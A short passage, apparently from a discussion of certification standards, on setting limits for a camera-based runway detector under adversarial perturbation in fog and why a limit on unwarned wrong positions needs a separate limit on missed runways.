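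The minimum for an attack in fog would be the hardest to set. A small perturbation can remove most of the contrast that dense fog leaves, so any network that relies on the camera alone may be unable to meet a strict limit on missed runways. The regulator could instead limit how often the system gives a wrong position without warning the crew. A detector could pass that test by reporting no runway on every such approach, so the regulator would still need the separate limit on misses in fog without an attack.
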